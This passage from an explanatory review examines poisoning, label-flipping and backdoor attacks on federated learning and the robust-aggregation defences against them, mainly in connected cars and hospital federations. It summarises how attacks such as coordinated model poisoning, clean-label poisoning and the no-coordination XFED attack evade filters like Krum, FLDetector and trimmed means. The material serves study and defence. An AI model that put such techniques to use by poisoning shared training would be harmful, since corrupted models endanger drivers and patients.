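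Thirty of the 100 cars were compromised. They labelled a hazardous class as a safe one and then trained as normal. When judging how slippery the road was, they labelled water as dry. In a second task they labelled gravel as asphalt, and in a third they labelled severely uneven roads as smooth.

Liu and Papadimitratos repeated the three tasks with six types of neural network. Under FedAvg, the attack raised the average share of hazardous images that the model took for the safe class from 5.2% to 40.9%. Overall accuracy fell much less, from 80.3% to 70.7%. (The published results contain the same three figures for two different networks on two different tasks. This is probably a copying error, but it would hardly change the averages.)

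The table shows results on the slipperiness task for one of the networks, DenseNet-121. DEFEND is an earlier defence by the same researchers. All figures are percentages.

| Method | Water recognised | Water taken for dry road | All images classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg, no attack | 78.0 | 5.2 | 86.2 |
| FedAvg | 29.7 | 41.1 | 78.9 |
| Krum | 28.2 | 28.0 | 66.4 |
| Trimmed mean | 25.8 | 37.8 | 78.5 |
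| Coordinate-wise median | 26.4 | 31.5 | 78.8 |
| DEFEND | 59.5 | 10.6 | 83.4 |
| FedTrident | 74.7 | 6.4 | 85.1 |

The models trained with the general-purpose robust rules recognised even less water than the model trained with the mean. Heterogeneity probably explains this, since healthy cars that have seen a lot of water are in the same position as the cancer centre.

Accuracy counts all mistakes equally, so Liu and Papadimitratos also calculate a score that penalises dangerous ones more. They rank the six road states from dry to ice and give a mistake the weight $(e/2)^{d}$, where $d$ is the number of ranks between the true state and the predicted one. Mistaking a wet road for a dry one counts 1.4 times as much as a correct answer, and mistaking ice for a dry road counts 4.6 times. However, the formula gives mistaking a dry road for ice the same weight as mistaking ice for a dry road,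 even though it would only make the car drive too slowly.

### How FedTrident finds, excludes and undoes false labels

The last layer of a classifier has one output neuron for each class. Falsely relabelling an image with features $a$ from water to dry adds $a$ to the gradient for the water neuron and subtracts $a$ from the gradient for the dry neuron, as follows from the softmax gradient in the section on poisoned data. The gradients for the other output neurons do not change.

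FedTrident therefore starts by looking for the two neurons that the attack affects. For each output neuron $l$, the server calculates

$$S_l = (1+I_l)\sum_k \lVert \Delta_{k,l}\rVert ,$$

where $\Delta_{k,l}$ is the change that car $k$ made to the parameters of that neuron. $I_l$ is zero if all the cars changed them in the same direction, and grows as the directions diverge. The server takes the two neurons with the highest scores and sorts the cars into two groups by their changes to these neurons. It discards the updates of the more tightly packed group. Compromised cars share one goal, so their changes resemble one another, while healthy cars' changes vary with the roads they have driven on.

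This approach can work even if compromised cars are in the majority in some rounds. If 40 of the 100 cars are compromised, they outnumber the healthy ones among the 20 selected cars in about one round in ten. With one small network, the attack on FedAvg succeeded on 46–55% of the hazardous images at this share, depending on the task. With FedTrident, the attack's success rate stayed below 8% at every share of compromised cars from 0% to 40%.

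Like ASMR, FedTrident always divides the clients into two groups, even if none is compromised. For federations without attackers, Liu and Papadimitratos report how often the model mistook the hazardous class for the safe one, but not how many healthy cars the server wrongly rejected.

The server excludes a car for the rest of training once its rating reaches zero. Every car starts at 0.8 and gains 0.05 whenever the server accepts its update. It loses 0.15 for a first rejection, 0.30 for a second in a row and 0.45 for a third. If the server rejects a car's first three updates, the rating therefore reaches zero. This takes about 15 rounds, because each car takes part in about one round in five.

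By then the server may have accepted some of the car's earlier updates, so it subtracts them from the shared model $w$:

$$w' = w - \frac{1}{M_a}\sum_{t}\Delta_a^{t} .$$

The sum covers the updates $\Delta_a^t$ that the server accepted from the excluded car $a$, and $M_a$ is the average number of updates the server combined in those rounds. If the car's updates to a parameter add up to 0.4 and the server averaged 16 updates each time, the server subtracts 0.025 from that parameter. This is an approximation, because the other cars have since trained on the contaminated model and the formula doesn't correct their updates.

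In the slipperiness task, the ResNet-18 model recognised 61% of water images with detection alone, 75% with exclusion as well and 88% with all three steps. Without an attack, it recognised only 72%. Subtracting updates that had pushed the model away from water probably made it slightly too likely to label images as water. For a car, that error is on the safe side, and overall accuracy was almost the same as without an attack.

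FedTrident also withstood attackers that changed their target class during training. But it requires access to each car's update and a way to link it to the same car's earlier ones, and secure aggregation would prevent both.

### A car that accelerates towards a braking one

In *Securing Autonomous Vehicle Systems via Twin-Aware Federated Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2026) studied a shared model that controls a car's accelerator and brakes directly, whereas a wrong road label affects the car's movements only indirectly. They built a motorway simulator from drone recordings of a road near Baltimore. Ten clients, two of them malicious, trained a driving policy by trial and error.

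Each test involved a platoon of five cars. The leading car braked to a stop, the shared policy controlled the next three cars, and a fifth car followed them. The policy used the gaps, speeds and accelerations to compute a new acceleration. Zhang and colleagues counted how often the cars stopped without a collision in more than 50,000 scenarios, excluding those in which a collision was unavoidable.

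With healthy clients and FedAvg, the cars stayed 4.8 to 20 metres apart and all stopped safely. With a poisoned policy, the leading car braked sharply while the car directly behind kept accelerating and hit it.

Such a crash can also happen without an attack. In a preliminary experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained a policy in a single, unvaried environment without any malicious clients. All three controlled cars kept accelerating after the leading car had started to brake, and crashed. An investigator who saw only the collision could not tell whether the policy had been poisoned or badly trained.

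The table gives the percentage of scenarios without a collision for four of the attacks. SecApp is the defence that Zhang and colleagues propose.

| What the malicious clients send | FedAvg | Median | Trimmed mean | Krum | SecApp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing malicious | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Random noise | 14.3 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Enlarged copies of their earlier gradients | 8.4 | 100 | 14.9 | 100 | 100 |
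| Gradients kept within the spread of the healthy ones | 12.7 | 100 | 100 | 1.7 | 100 |
| Gradients designed to defeat the server's rule | 14.5 | 11.5 | 7.1 | 13.7 | 100 |

Of these attacks, random noise most resembles a malfunction, and the median, the trimmed mean and Krum all withstood it. They failed mainly against gradients designed to get past them. FedPG-BR, the filter for faulty robots described earlier, also withstood the noise but fell to about 10% under another designed attack.

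SecApp finds a central gradient much as FedPG-BR does, using a distance $\psi$ as the threshold for counting gradients as close to one another. It then measures how far this centre lies from the previous round's combined gradient, and averages all the gradients that lie no more than $\lambda$ times as far from it.

Of the values that Zhang and colleagues tried for the two settings, only $\psi=1$ and $\lambda=10$ withstood every attack. With $\psi=0.1$, the cars collided in 18% of scenarios even without malicious clients, because the server discarded too many healthy gradients. With $\psi=5$, one attack reduced the share of collision-free scenarios to 35%. An operator with different cars or roads would have to find suitable values again, without knowing which attack to expect.

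The convergence proof requires $(\lambda+1)d\le\psi$, where $d$ is the distance between the centre and the previous combined gradient. It therefore covers the default settings, $\lambda=10$ and $\psi=1$, only in the narrow range where $d$ is at most about 0.09. The proof also requires malicious clients to be in the minority. In the simulations, SecApp prevented every collision with up to 40% malicious clients but failed when more than half were malicious.

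### Intrusion detection inside the car

The brakes, engine and other parts of a car exchange messages over an internal network, usually the Controller Area Network (CAN) bus. The bus has no built-in way to check who sent a message, so an intruder with access can imitate another part. Manufacturers could use federated learning to train a monitor that recognises forged messages, but a compromised car could then corrupt the training so that the monitor ignores them.

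Uddin, Nayeem and Bhuiyan (2026), in *Robust Federated Learning for Anomaly Detection in Connected Autonomous Vehicle Networks*, compared six aggregation rules for this task. They simulated ten cars with 20,000 recorded messages each. The share of attack messages ranged from 10% at one car to 90% at another, and up to four cars were malicious. Without an attack, the F1 score was about 0.91 under every rule. With four malicious cars, the best rule depended on what those cars did:

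- When they swapped the labels of normal and attack messages, the F1 score fell to 0.69 under FedAvg. MultiKrum kept it at 0.89 and the geometric median at 0.88.
- When they made their updates five times as large, the geometric median and the coordinate-wise median both kept the score at about 0.91, while FedAvg and the trimmed mean did badly.
- When they planted a backdoor, the model classified more than 95% of messages with the trigger as normal under FedAvg and both medians. Under MultiKrum it did so for only 4%.

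The trimmed mean did badly because it was set to drop only one value from each end, although four cars were malicious. Dropping three from each end raised its score from 0.65 to 0.83 against enlarged updates, and from 0.66 to 0.75 against swapped labels.

The coordinate-wise median can limit large errors but still allow a backdoor. If the four malicious cars all report a higher value for some parameter than the six healthy ones, the median is the mean of the fifth and sixth values, which are the two highest healthy ones. The median stays within the healthy range, but at its upper end. If this happens in every round, the model can gradually learn the trigger.

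MultiKrum may have stopped the backdoor because it scores each update by its distance to its nearest neighbours. With ten clients and $f=4$, it uses the four nearest. Only three other cars are malicious, so a malicious car's score always includes the distance to at least one healthy car's update. This doesn't guarantee that MultiKrum will reject malicious updates, since four malicious cars in ten exceed the limit in Krum's proof.

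The scores also don't show how well such a monitor would work in traffic. Almost half the recorded messages came from attacks, while on a real car's network nearly every message is normal. Such a network can carry thousands of messages a second, so a monitor that misclassified 1% of normal messages would raise dozens of false alarms every second. Uddin and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated cars differ only in their share of attack messages. Real manufacturers assign different meanings to the same codes, which would make healthy updates differ more and attacks harder to detect.

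### Cars that learn from their neighbours

Cars can also exchange models directly, without a server, when they are within radio range. *Distributed Federated Learning for Vehicular Network Security* (Demir, Jafari and colleagues, 2025) simulated this with 100 vehicles, 94 of which had data. Each vehicle learned to recognise messages from an attacker who floods the network. It trained a model on its own data, averaged it with its neighbours' models, and repeated both steps as the traffic moved.

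Sharing models helped every vehicle. Average accuracy was 68% when the vehicles trained alone and 80% when they shared models, and the least accurate vehicle improved from 47% to 70%. Vehicles in larger connected groups tended to end up with better models.

Demir and colleagues then attacked the vehicles with the most neighbours. In one test they jammed the radio links through which these vehicles received models. In another they flipped all the labels in the vehicles' training data, and in a third they did both. The table gives the average accuracy (%).

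| Vehicles attacked | Jammed | All labels flipped | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| 25 | 76 | 72 | 73 |
| 47 | 74 | 64 | 65 |
| 70 | 69 | 54 | 56 |

Jamming can only take away the benefit of cooperation, because a vehicle cut off from the others still learns from its own data. Even with all the vehicles jammed, average accuracy is 68%. Flipped labels can reduce average accuracy below that. With 25 poisoned vehicles, about a quarter of those with data, cooperation was still better on average than learning alone, but with 47 it was worse.

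In a simple example of how the corruption spreads, five cars drive in a line, and each can communicate only with the cars directly ahead and behind. In each round, every car averages its model with its neighbours' models. The first car keeps training on false labels, so one of its parameters stays wrong by 1.

| Round | Error at second car | Error at third car | Error at fourth car |
|---|---|---|---|
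| 1 | 0.33 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.44 | 0.11 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.52 | 0.19 | 0.04 |

The fourth car now has a corrupted model, although it has never exchanged anything with the first. Training on correct data would reduce the errors, but the first car reintroduces them in every round. If the fourth car leaves this group and joins another, it takes the errors with it.

This also explains why jamming sometimes raised accuracy when the labels were already flipped. Cutting the links stops some of the corruption from spreading, along with useful knowledge. The effect isn't reliable. When Demir and colleagues chose the vehicles by accuracy instead of by number of neighbours, adding 25 jammed vehicles to 47 poisoned ones reduced accuracy from 66% to 48%.

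In the follow-up *Targeted Attacks and Defenses for Distributed Federated Learning in Vehicular Networks*, Demir, Erpek and colleagues (2025) planted backdoors in the same kind of network and concluded that sharing models makes the vehicles considerably more resilient. After an attacker poisoned a tenth of its data, a vehicle that trained alone missed 94% of malicious messages with the trigger. When the vehicles shared models, poisoning ten of them raised the average miss rate to just over 20%, and the attacker had to poison 70 to raise it to 90%.

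However, this compares one vehicle with the average over a whole network. An attacker who poisons a vehicle that trains alone deceives only that vehicle. If all 94 trained alone and behaved like the one tested, poisoning ten would give a network average of about 11%, and reaching 90% would take about 90 poisoned vehicles. Sharing therefore protects the vehicles that the attacker poisons but exposes all the others, and it made the network as a whole easier to attack.

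### Altered records with correct labels

Defences that look for false labels can miss an attack that doesn't change the labels. *Clean-label Poisoning Attack and Defense Game for Federated Learning in Vehicular Networks* (Sagduyu, Erpek and colleagues, 2026) simulated cars that altered a tenth of their normal messages to resemble malicious ones but kept the label "normal". The shared model then accepted malicious messages with the same features. Its accuracy on unaltered messages hardly changed, and the attack succeeded more often as the number of compromised cars grew. The proposed defence kept the attack's success low by finding records that don't fit their labels and relabelling or removing them before training. But each car has to run the defence on its own data, so an intruder with full control of a car could presumably switch it off.

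Poisoning might also affect world models, which predict how a scene will develop so that a car can plan its next move. A car with a poisoned world model could recognise a pedestrian correctly but wrongly predict that the pedestrian will stay on the pavement. Liu and Papadimitratos name driving based on world models as a future use for FedTrident, but their experiments cover only road conditions.

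### Broken sensors compared with attacks

None of these simulations includes a broken camera or lidar, the laser sensor that many self-driving cars use to measure distances. The message records that Demir and colleagues used contain errors from faulty sensors, but both studies selected only the flooding attacks.

FedTrident would probably be poor at detecting a dirty lens. A false label changes the gradients of two output neurons, but a blurred image changes the features $a$, which appear in the gradient of every output neuron. The server would therefore have no particular pair of neurons to examine. The blur also isn't directed at a common goal, so the affected cars might not form the tight group that the server looks for.

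A fault in the labelling software could look much more like an attack. Liu and Papadimitratos assume that drivers or annotation tools supply the labels. If such a tool labelled water as dry road in low sun, every car that used it would send the same kind of model update as a compromised car. FedTrident might then exclude these cars, which would protect the model but wrongly identify their owners as attackers. A manufacturer can accidentally introduce such a fault into many cars with one software update, whereas an intruder would have to break into many cars to have the same effect.

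### Release tests and emergency brakes

In the simulations, a poisoned model goes straight from training to the road, but a manufacturer would normally test it first. According to Zhang and colleagues, a learned driving policy must avoid collisions in at least 99.95% of validation scenarios to count as ready for use, which would allow 25 collisions in their 50,000 scenarios. Under FedAvg, all of the attacked policies collided in more than 70% of scenarios, so none would have passed. The fleet could then have kept its previous version, and the attack would have wasted the training without causing a crash.

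Release tests are less reliable against targeted attacks. The road classifier's overall accuracy fell from 86% to 79%, which an engineer might blame on a difficult batch of images. Checking the results for water separately would have revealed the problem. A backdoor in the intrusion monitor would be even harder to find.

The platoon simulation also gives the learned policy sole control of the speed. Many real cars have a separate emergency braking system, which might have stopped the second car even as the policy tried to accelerate, so the simulation may overstate the danger of a poisoned policy. It may also understate the danger of a healthy policy, because it lets cars brake at up to 12 metres per second squared, which is harder than most road cars can manage even on dry asphalt.

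Liu and Papadimitratos counted misclassified photographs of road conditions, but did not measure whether such errors would cause accidents. The only vehicle hardware they used was a small computer suitable for cars, on which the models took 10 to 51 milliseconds to classify an image. A car that mistakes a flooded road for a dry one may still have stability control, but this reacts only once the tyres are losing their grip. Recognising the water from a distance was meant to prevent that loss of grip.

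## Tests of whether attacks and defences hold under realistic conditions

Most of the poisoning experiments described so far give the attacker control of between 10% and 40% of the clients. Since 2021 researchers have disputed whether such results apply to working federations. One side argues that attackers can rarely control so many clients, and that attacks are weaker in more realistic simulations. The other argues that malware could infect that many devices, and that most defences would then fail. Both sides mostly consider phones, so their arguments apply only partly to hospitals.

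### A quarter of a billion phones

Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) argue in *Back to the Drawing Board* that leading attack papers give the attacker an unrealistically large share of the clients. In those papers, the attacker controls up to 25% of them. Google's phone keyboard, which uses federated learning to predict the next word, has about a billion installations, so 25% would be 250 million phones. They regard even 1% as impractically high for federations of devices.

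They therefore tested much smaller shares under the plain mean. The table gives the accuracy of the shared model (%).

| Task | No attack | Data poisoning by 0.1% of clients | Model poisoning by 0.01% of clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten characters | 83.4 | 81.4 | 73.4 |
| Small colour photographs | 86.6 | 85.1 | 82.9 |
| Shopping records | 85.4 | 85.3 | 76.4 |

Shejwalkar and colleagues concluded that even the plain mean is highly robust in practice. Their data-poisoning results support this, but their model-poisoning results support it only partly, because attacks by one client in 10,000 lowered the character model's accuracy by ten points. With robust rules, attacks by 1% of clients lowered accuracy by less than one point in most settings. Norm-bounding, in which the server shortens any update above a set length, takes little computation and protected the model about as well as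 more elaborate rules. Some of the elaborate rules lowered accuracy even without an attack. On unevenly divided photographs, Krum reached only 46.9%, compared with 86.6% for the mean.

Shejwalkar and colleagues reported that data poisoning was completely ineffective in federations of organisations. They also argued that model poisoning is unlikely there, because contracts bind the participants and professionals maintain the software. The result about data poisoning isn't general, since pure noise at one of four centres ruined the model in the experiment with brain scans. Contracts may deter a hospital from sabotage, but they don't prevent accidents such as a software migration swapping two diagnosis codes.

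### Backdoors that come and go

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, tested backdoor attacks in a simulated federation of 100 clients with several realistic complications at once. In each round, the server picked ten clients at random and combined their updates with FedAvg. The attacker controlled between 1 and 10 clients. Clients held different mixes of classes. Those with slow devices made fewer passes through their data, and those with poor connections often failed to deliver their updates.

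Of the six datasets, two contain images, two contain text and two are tables. One of the tables contains 67,330 hospital discharge records from Texas, which the model had to sort into 100 categories. For comparison, Chen and colleagues ran the attacks in an idealised federation with evenly mixed data, equally fast devices and reliable connections.

Chen and colleagues also changed how an attack's success is measured. Researchers usually report the share of inputs with the trigger that the model misclassifies after the last round of training. If that share alternates between 90% and 10% from one round to the next, the reported result is 90% whenever training happens to end on a high round. Chen and colleagues instead averaged the success rate over the last tenth of training, which is 50 rounds for text and tabular data and 200 for images, and reported how much it varied. In the example, the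 average is 50% with a standard deviation of 40 points. They also averaged accuracy on ordinary inputs over the same rounds, because an operator will soon notice a backdoor that greatly reduces it.

In the idealised federation, several attacks succeeded almost every time on many of the datasets. Under realistic conditions the results depended heavily on the data:

- On the hospital records, an attack called EdgeCase remained effective and cost little accuracy. It targets rare, untypical inputs. The three other attacks did much worse at every share of compromised clients.
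- On the shopping records, an attack that divides the trigger among several clients did well at one particular share, but ordinary accuracy collapsed at the same share.
- On the colour photographs and both text collections, several attacks still had high success rates.

Attack success rates often fluctuated during the last tenth of training, and adding compromised clients did not always strengthen an attack. Chen and colleagues conclude that idealised tests substantially overstate the risk, although backdoors remain a threat. The results for hospital records are the least reassuring. An ordinary accuracy test contains few rare inputs, so it is unlikely to reveal an attack that targets them.

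Chen and colleagues used no defences, so their results apply only to unprotected federations. They also left out their incomplete results for untargeted attacks, the kind that Shejwalkar and colleagues studied. One of the weak attacks, model replacement, normally works by enlarging the malicious update. Chen and colleagues ruled out enlargement as too conspicuous, which may be why the attack was weak. The settings they list for the two federations differ only in data, devices and connections, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference in results, if any, comes from the random choice of clients.

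### Ten clients out of a hundred, or ten hospitals out of ten

Random selection matters because it keeps the attacker out of many rounds. If $m$ of $N$ clients are compromised and the server picks $n$ at random, the chance that a round includes no attacker is

$$\binom{N-m}{n}\bigg/\binom{N}{n} .$$

The table applies this formula to federations of different sizes.

| Federation | Compromised clients | Rounds without an attacker | Attackers' average share of a round |
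|---|---|---|---|
| 100 clients, 10 picked per round | 1 | 90% | 1% |
| 100 clients, 10 picked per round | 5 | 58% | 5% |
| 100 clients, 10 picked per round | 10 | 33% | 10% |
| 50,000 clients, 500 picked per round | 500 | 0.6% | 1% |
| Ten hospitals, all taking part | 1 | 0% | 10% |

With five compromised clients in a hundred, the longest gap in 500 rounds without an update from any of them would typically last about ten rounds. During that gap, the healthy clients train the model on correct data and may erase part of the backdoor. A compromised hospital among ten takes part in every round, so it sends 500 poisoned updates in 500 rounds, while the five clients together send about 250. The hospital can also keep its updates small, because the backdoor doesn't have to survive long gaps.

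Ten compromised clients in a hundred have the same average weight as the one hospital, but their weight varies between rounds. A third of the rounds include none of them, and about a quarter include two or more. Chen and colleagues didn't test an attacker with a tenth of the weight in every round, so their finding that backdoors are unstable may not apply to hospitals.

It may not hold for large fleets either. When the server picks 500 clients per round, almost every round includes an attacker even if only 1% of the clients are compromised. The attacker's weight is then small but nearly constant. The simulation by Chen and colleagues has gaps largely because the server picks so few clients.

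One of their calculations also understates how common persistent attacks are. They put the chance of an attack in five successive rounds at 0.001%, but this is the chance that the server picks one particular client in all five. If ten clients are compromised, the chance that each of the five rounds includes at least one of them is about 13%.

### How a test can make a defence look strong

Unrealistic conditions can distort tests of defences too. In *Decoding FL Defenses*, Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues (2025) reviewed 50 papers that propose defences and identified six testing choices that can mislead readers.

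| Choice in the test | Share of the papers |
|---|---|
| Handwritten digits as the only data | About 30% |
| The same mix of data at every client | About 50% |
| One gradient per round instead of FedAvg | About 40% |
| No large federation of devices | 76% |
| Only simple attacks | About 40% |
| No results for individual clients | 96% |

Khan and colleagues then retested three defences to see how much these choices matter. With 20% malicious clients, the trimmed mean lost at most about two points on handwritten digits when clients trained with FedAvg, but up to 50 on colour photographs. Digits are so easy to classify that a model can learn them despite the attack, so success on digits is weak evidence that the defence works.

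FLDetector is a defence that predicts each client's next update from its earlier ones and removes clients that deviate too far from the prediction. It caught every malicious client on slightly altered images of digits and clothes, but none on characters from 300 real writers, whose handwriting naturally differs. Khan and colleagues also designed an attack against FLDetector. In one test of this attack on digits, with 20% malicious clients, FLDetector removed 45% of the healthy clients and kept all the malicious ones.

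Khan and colleagues found that uneven data reduced accuracy much more under attack than without one. They made the classes less evenly spread by lowering a parameter from 0.5 to 0.1. On images of clothes, this reduced the trimmed mean's accuracy from 88% to 86% without an attack and from 80% to 59% under attack. A stronger attack reduced it to 51%. Chen and colleagues set the same parameter to 0.9, so the data in their "practical" federation were still fairly even.

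Some of the six choices exaggerate the attack instead. When each client sent one gradient per round, training on digits took 2,000 rounds and the attack cut accuracy from 96% to 81%. With FedAvg, training took 50 rounds and accuracy fell only from 98% to 96%, because the attacker had far fewer rounds in which to act. Large federations can also be harder to damage. Khan and colleagues trained a language model on posts by 342,477 users of a programming forum, with only 50 users picked per round. An attacker with 20% of the users still did serious damage, but one with less than 2% had no effect, even when the server took a plain mean of the updates.

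Overall accuracy can hide harm to small classes. Khan and colleagues removed 90% of the photographs in nine of ten classes and attacked the trimmed mean again. The average accuracy per class was only 27%, but the one large class raised overall accuracy to 48%. This made the unbalanced federation seem to withstand the attack better than the balanced one, which had an overall accuracy of 43%.

The third defence, FedRecover, tries to repair a poisoned model by estimating most of the updates that healthy clients would have sent. In one test it reached about 76% accuracy, while retraining from scratch without the malicious clients reached about 80% with the same number of real updates. Unlike retraining, FedRecover also requires the server to store every old update, which took about 200 gigabytes in a run with handwritten digits.

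### An attack that needs no coordination

Many strong attacks require the compromised clients to exchange information in every round so that their updates match, which sceptics argue takes a lot of resources and is easy to detect. In response, *XFED* (Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan, 2026) presents an attack in which each compromised client works alone, using only its own data and the shared models it receives, without information about which aggregation rule the server uses.

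The main tests gave the attacker control of 20% of the clients and mostly used evenly mixed data. The table shows by how many percentage points the stronger of two versions of the attack lowered accuracy, averaged over the last tenth of training. FLAME filters out updates with unusual directions. FLTrust compares each client's update with one that the server computes from a small trusted dataset.

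| Defence | Handwritten digits | Colour photographs |
|---|---|---|
| None (FedAvg) | 81.4 | 76.5 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 12.2 | 26.1 |
| Trimmed mean | 15.2 | 51.2 |
| MultiKrum | 12.5 | 21.9 |
| FLAME | 79.2 | 67.5 |
| FLTrust | 7.4 | 8.8 |

Under FedAvg, accuracy on the photographs fell to 10%, the same as guessing among ten classes. On digits, five defences, including FLAME, failed when as few as 5% of the clients were malicious. Mouri and colleagues therefore conclude that FedAvg alone cannot protect real systems. They recommend FLTrust where the server can collect trusted data, but the data must be balanced. When they skewed the trusted data towards some classes in the shopping task, accuracy fell from 73.9% to 61.9%.

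The dispute is more about what share of devices an attacker can control than about what an attacker with a given share can do. Mouri and colleagues suggest that attackers could infect many devices through malicious apps, security holes and compromised software updates, and cite real malware that spread unnoticed. But none of their examples involved an attack on a federation, and an attacker would have to infect 200 million phones to control 20% of those with Google's keyboard. An attack that needs no coordination is easier to run once the devices are infected, but infecting them is just as hard.

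In a federation of ten hospitals, a single bad site makes up 10% of the participants, ten times the share that Shejwalkar and colleagues call impractically high. Reaching 20% would take two hospitals, and Mouri and colleagues consider it extremely difficult to breach several well-guarded organisations. However, a compromised update to shared record software could reach both at once.

### How secure aggregation hides an update

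Nearly all the defences above require the server to examine individual updates. Secure aggregation prevents this by revealing only the sum of the updates. Many federations want secure aggregation because an individual update can reveal something about the records used to compute it.

In the common version, each pair of clients agrees on a secret random number, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts. Suppose three hospitals have the updates 2, 3 and 4. The first and second agree on 50, the first and third on −20, and the second and third on 7.

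| Hospital | Update | Calculation | Number sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 2 + 50 − 20 | 32 |
| Second | 3 | 3 − 50 + 7 | −40 |
| Third | 4 | 4 + 20 − 7 | 17 |

The three numbers sent look random, but they add up to 9, just as the updates do. The server can therefore calculate the mean, 3, which is all that FedAvg needs when the hospitals have equal weights. The work rises steeply with the number of participants, because ten hospitals form 45 pairs and a thousand devices form 499,500. If a hospital crashes after the others have added their random numbers, those numbers no longer cancel out, and the remaining hospitals have to help the server remove them.

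Suppose that a fault changes the third hospital's update from 4 to 400. The hospital sends 413, and the sum becomes 405. The server may detect that the sum is implausible, but it can't tell which hospital is responsible. It can't sort the updates to find a median, measure the distances that Krum uses, or scale down the update that is too large. If the fault only changes the 4 to a 5, the sum gives no sign that anything is wrong.

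Nearest-neighbour mixing helps robust rules cope with differences between hospitals, but it is especially hard to use when updates are hidden from the server. As *Private Aggregation for Byzantine-Resilient Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2025) explains, the server would have to carry out both the mixing and the robust rule without seeing any update.

### The cost of filtering hidden updates

One solution is to use two servers. Each client splits its update into two random-looking parts that add up to the real one, and sends one part to each server. Neither server can read the update, but together they can calculate with it. Each server can add up its own parts without contacting the other, but every multiplication requires them to exchange messages. Measuring the distance between two updates takes one multiplication per parameter.

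Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Framework for Privacy-Preserving and Byzantine-robust Federated Learning*, measured how much time and traffic this takes for FLAME with an image model of 11 million parameters. Their own framework, ABBR, first compresses the updates. With 32 clients, the servers use a random matrix to reduce each update to 2,332 numbers, which roughly preserves the distances between updates. Both servers know the matrix, so they don't need to exchange messages for this step. They then filter the compressed updates and average the full versions of those that remain. The table gives the time and the traffic between the servers for one round.

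| Clients | Time without compression | Traffic without compression | Time with ABBR | Traffic with ABBR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 18 minutes | 1,175 GB | 25 seconds | 0.3 GB |
| 16 | 65 minutes | 4,435 GB | 57 seconds | 0.9 GB |
| 32 | 4.1 hours | 17,217 GB | 133 seconds | 3.7 GB |

A small group of hospitals could perhaps accept the longer times. Eight hospitals training for 20 rounds would need six extra hours, but their servers would also have to exchange more than 23 terabytes of data. Neither time nor traffic is much of an obstacle with ABBR.

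Compression did little harm to the filters. Without attackers, accuracy usually fell by at most 0.6 points and never by more than 2.5. Zhang and colleagues tested robustness without the private calculations, so they never ran the complete system under attack. ABBR also works only with rules that accept or reject whole updates. A median would require the servers to compare hidden values for every parameter, which takes more resources than multiplying them. Hospitals that adopt ABBR would therefore depend on filters such as Krum and FLAME, which may reject the cancer centre's entire update.

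The two servers must also not share what they receive. Herath, Rahulamathavan and colleagues (2025) found in *DSFL* that an earlier two-server system, LSFL, was weaker still, because a single dishonest client could help one server uncover everyone's updates. In LSFL, the second server sends the first the difference between each client's hidden part and the overall average. If one client reveals its hidden part to the first server, that server can work out the average and then every other client's hidden part.

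DSFL, their replacement, compares averages of groups of clients, and Herath and colleagues report an overhead of 55.9 milliseconds and 1,088 kilobytes per round. The data figure seems too low for a large model, since a single update with 11 million parameters takes about 44 megabytes in 32-bit format. The accuracy results are also hard to interpret. On photographs with 100 classes, DSFL reached 68.6% accuracy with 20% malicious clients, while FedAvg reached 55.2% with none. Removing bad updates can't explain why a model under attack did better than one that wasn't, so the two methods were probably not trained equally well.

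Another approach leaves the updates visible but adds random noise to them. This is a form of differential privacy, which limits how much anyone can learn about a single participant from the result. *Differentially private federated learning with Byzantine-robust aggregation* (2026) combined it with a trimmed mean in a simulation of banks and hospitals where 5 of 20 clients were malicious. The combination roughly quadrupled the F1 score for the rarer class compared with FedAvg. The trimmed mean did better still without noise, and its advantage over FedAvg shrank as the noise increased. Noise spreads out the healthy updates, which makes a faulty one harder to recognise.

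### What the platforms offer

Few federated learning platforms include any of these defences. Of the 14 platforms that Chen and colleagues surveyed, 11 listed no protection against poisoning. The exceptions were IBM's platform, which offers Krum, and Flower and Alibaba's FederatedScope, which both offer Krum and Bulyan. All 14 platforms support at least one method of protecting privacy, and seven support secure aggregation.

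The survey doesn't establish what hospitals can use today. It leaves out NVIDIA FLARE and OpenFL, two platforms designed with medical federations in mind. For several others it cites descriptions from 2020, so it may omit features added later.

A list of features also doesn't show which ones work together. IBM's platform and Flower both list Krum and secure aggregation, but a hospital can't assume that it can use the two features at the same time on either platform.

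## What has been observed in deployed systems

Most of the evidence so far comes from simulations, in which researchers choose the fault and know when it begins. In a deployed federation, separate organisations train on their own computers and data, and have to find out for themselves what went wrong. Readers can't always tell from a title which kind of study a paper reports. *Personalized Federated Framework for OMOP-CDM MultiHospital Data*, by Manjah, Remacle and colleagues, describes a method for predicting which patients will return to hospital within 30 days. They tested it on synthetic patients and on records from one Boston hospital (the MIMIC-IV database), which they divided among simulated clients. Their trial across real hospitals was still under way.

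A test like this can show whether a method copes with unevenly divided data, but it can't include two problems that have occurred in real federations: a nightly backup that cut a hospital off, and two radiology departments that drew the edge of a tumour differently.

### Forty-nine sites and one set of wrong outlines

Pati, Baid and colleagues (2022), in *Federated learning enables big data for rare cancer boundary detection*, describe the Federated Tumor Segmentation (FeTS) initiative, the largest medical federation of its time. Its model outlines glioblastoma, a rare and aggressive brain tumour, on MRI scans. The study included 71 sites and 6,314 patients, but only 49 sites, with 5,493 patients, trained the model over the network. The organisers trained a starting model on 231 cases that another 16 sites had already published. The remaining six sites, with 590 patients, only tested the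 result.

The main measure was the Dice score, which compares the area $A$ that the model outlines with the area $B$ that an expert outlines:

$$\text{Dice} = \frac{2\,|A\cap B|}{|A|+|B|}$$

If each outline covers 100 points of the scan and they share 80, the score is 0.8. At the six test sites, the final model scored 15–27% higher than the starting model, depending on the part of the tumour.

Reaching that point took a great many emails and conference calls. Sites ran into errors with TLS, the protocol that encrypts connections, and training sometimes stopped while the organisers looked for problems that were harming the shared model.

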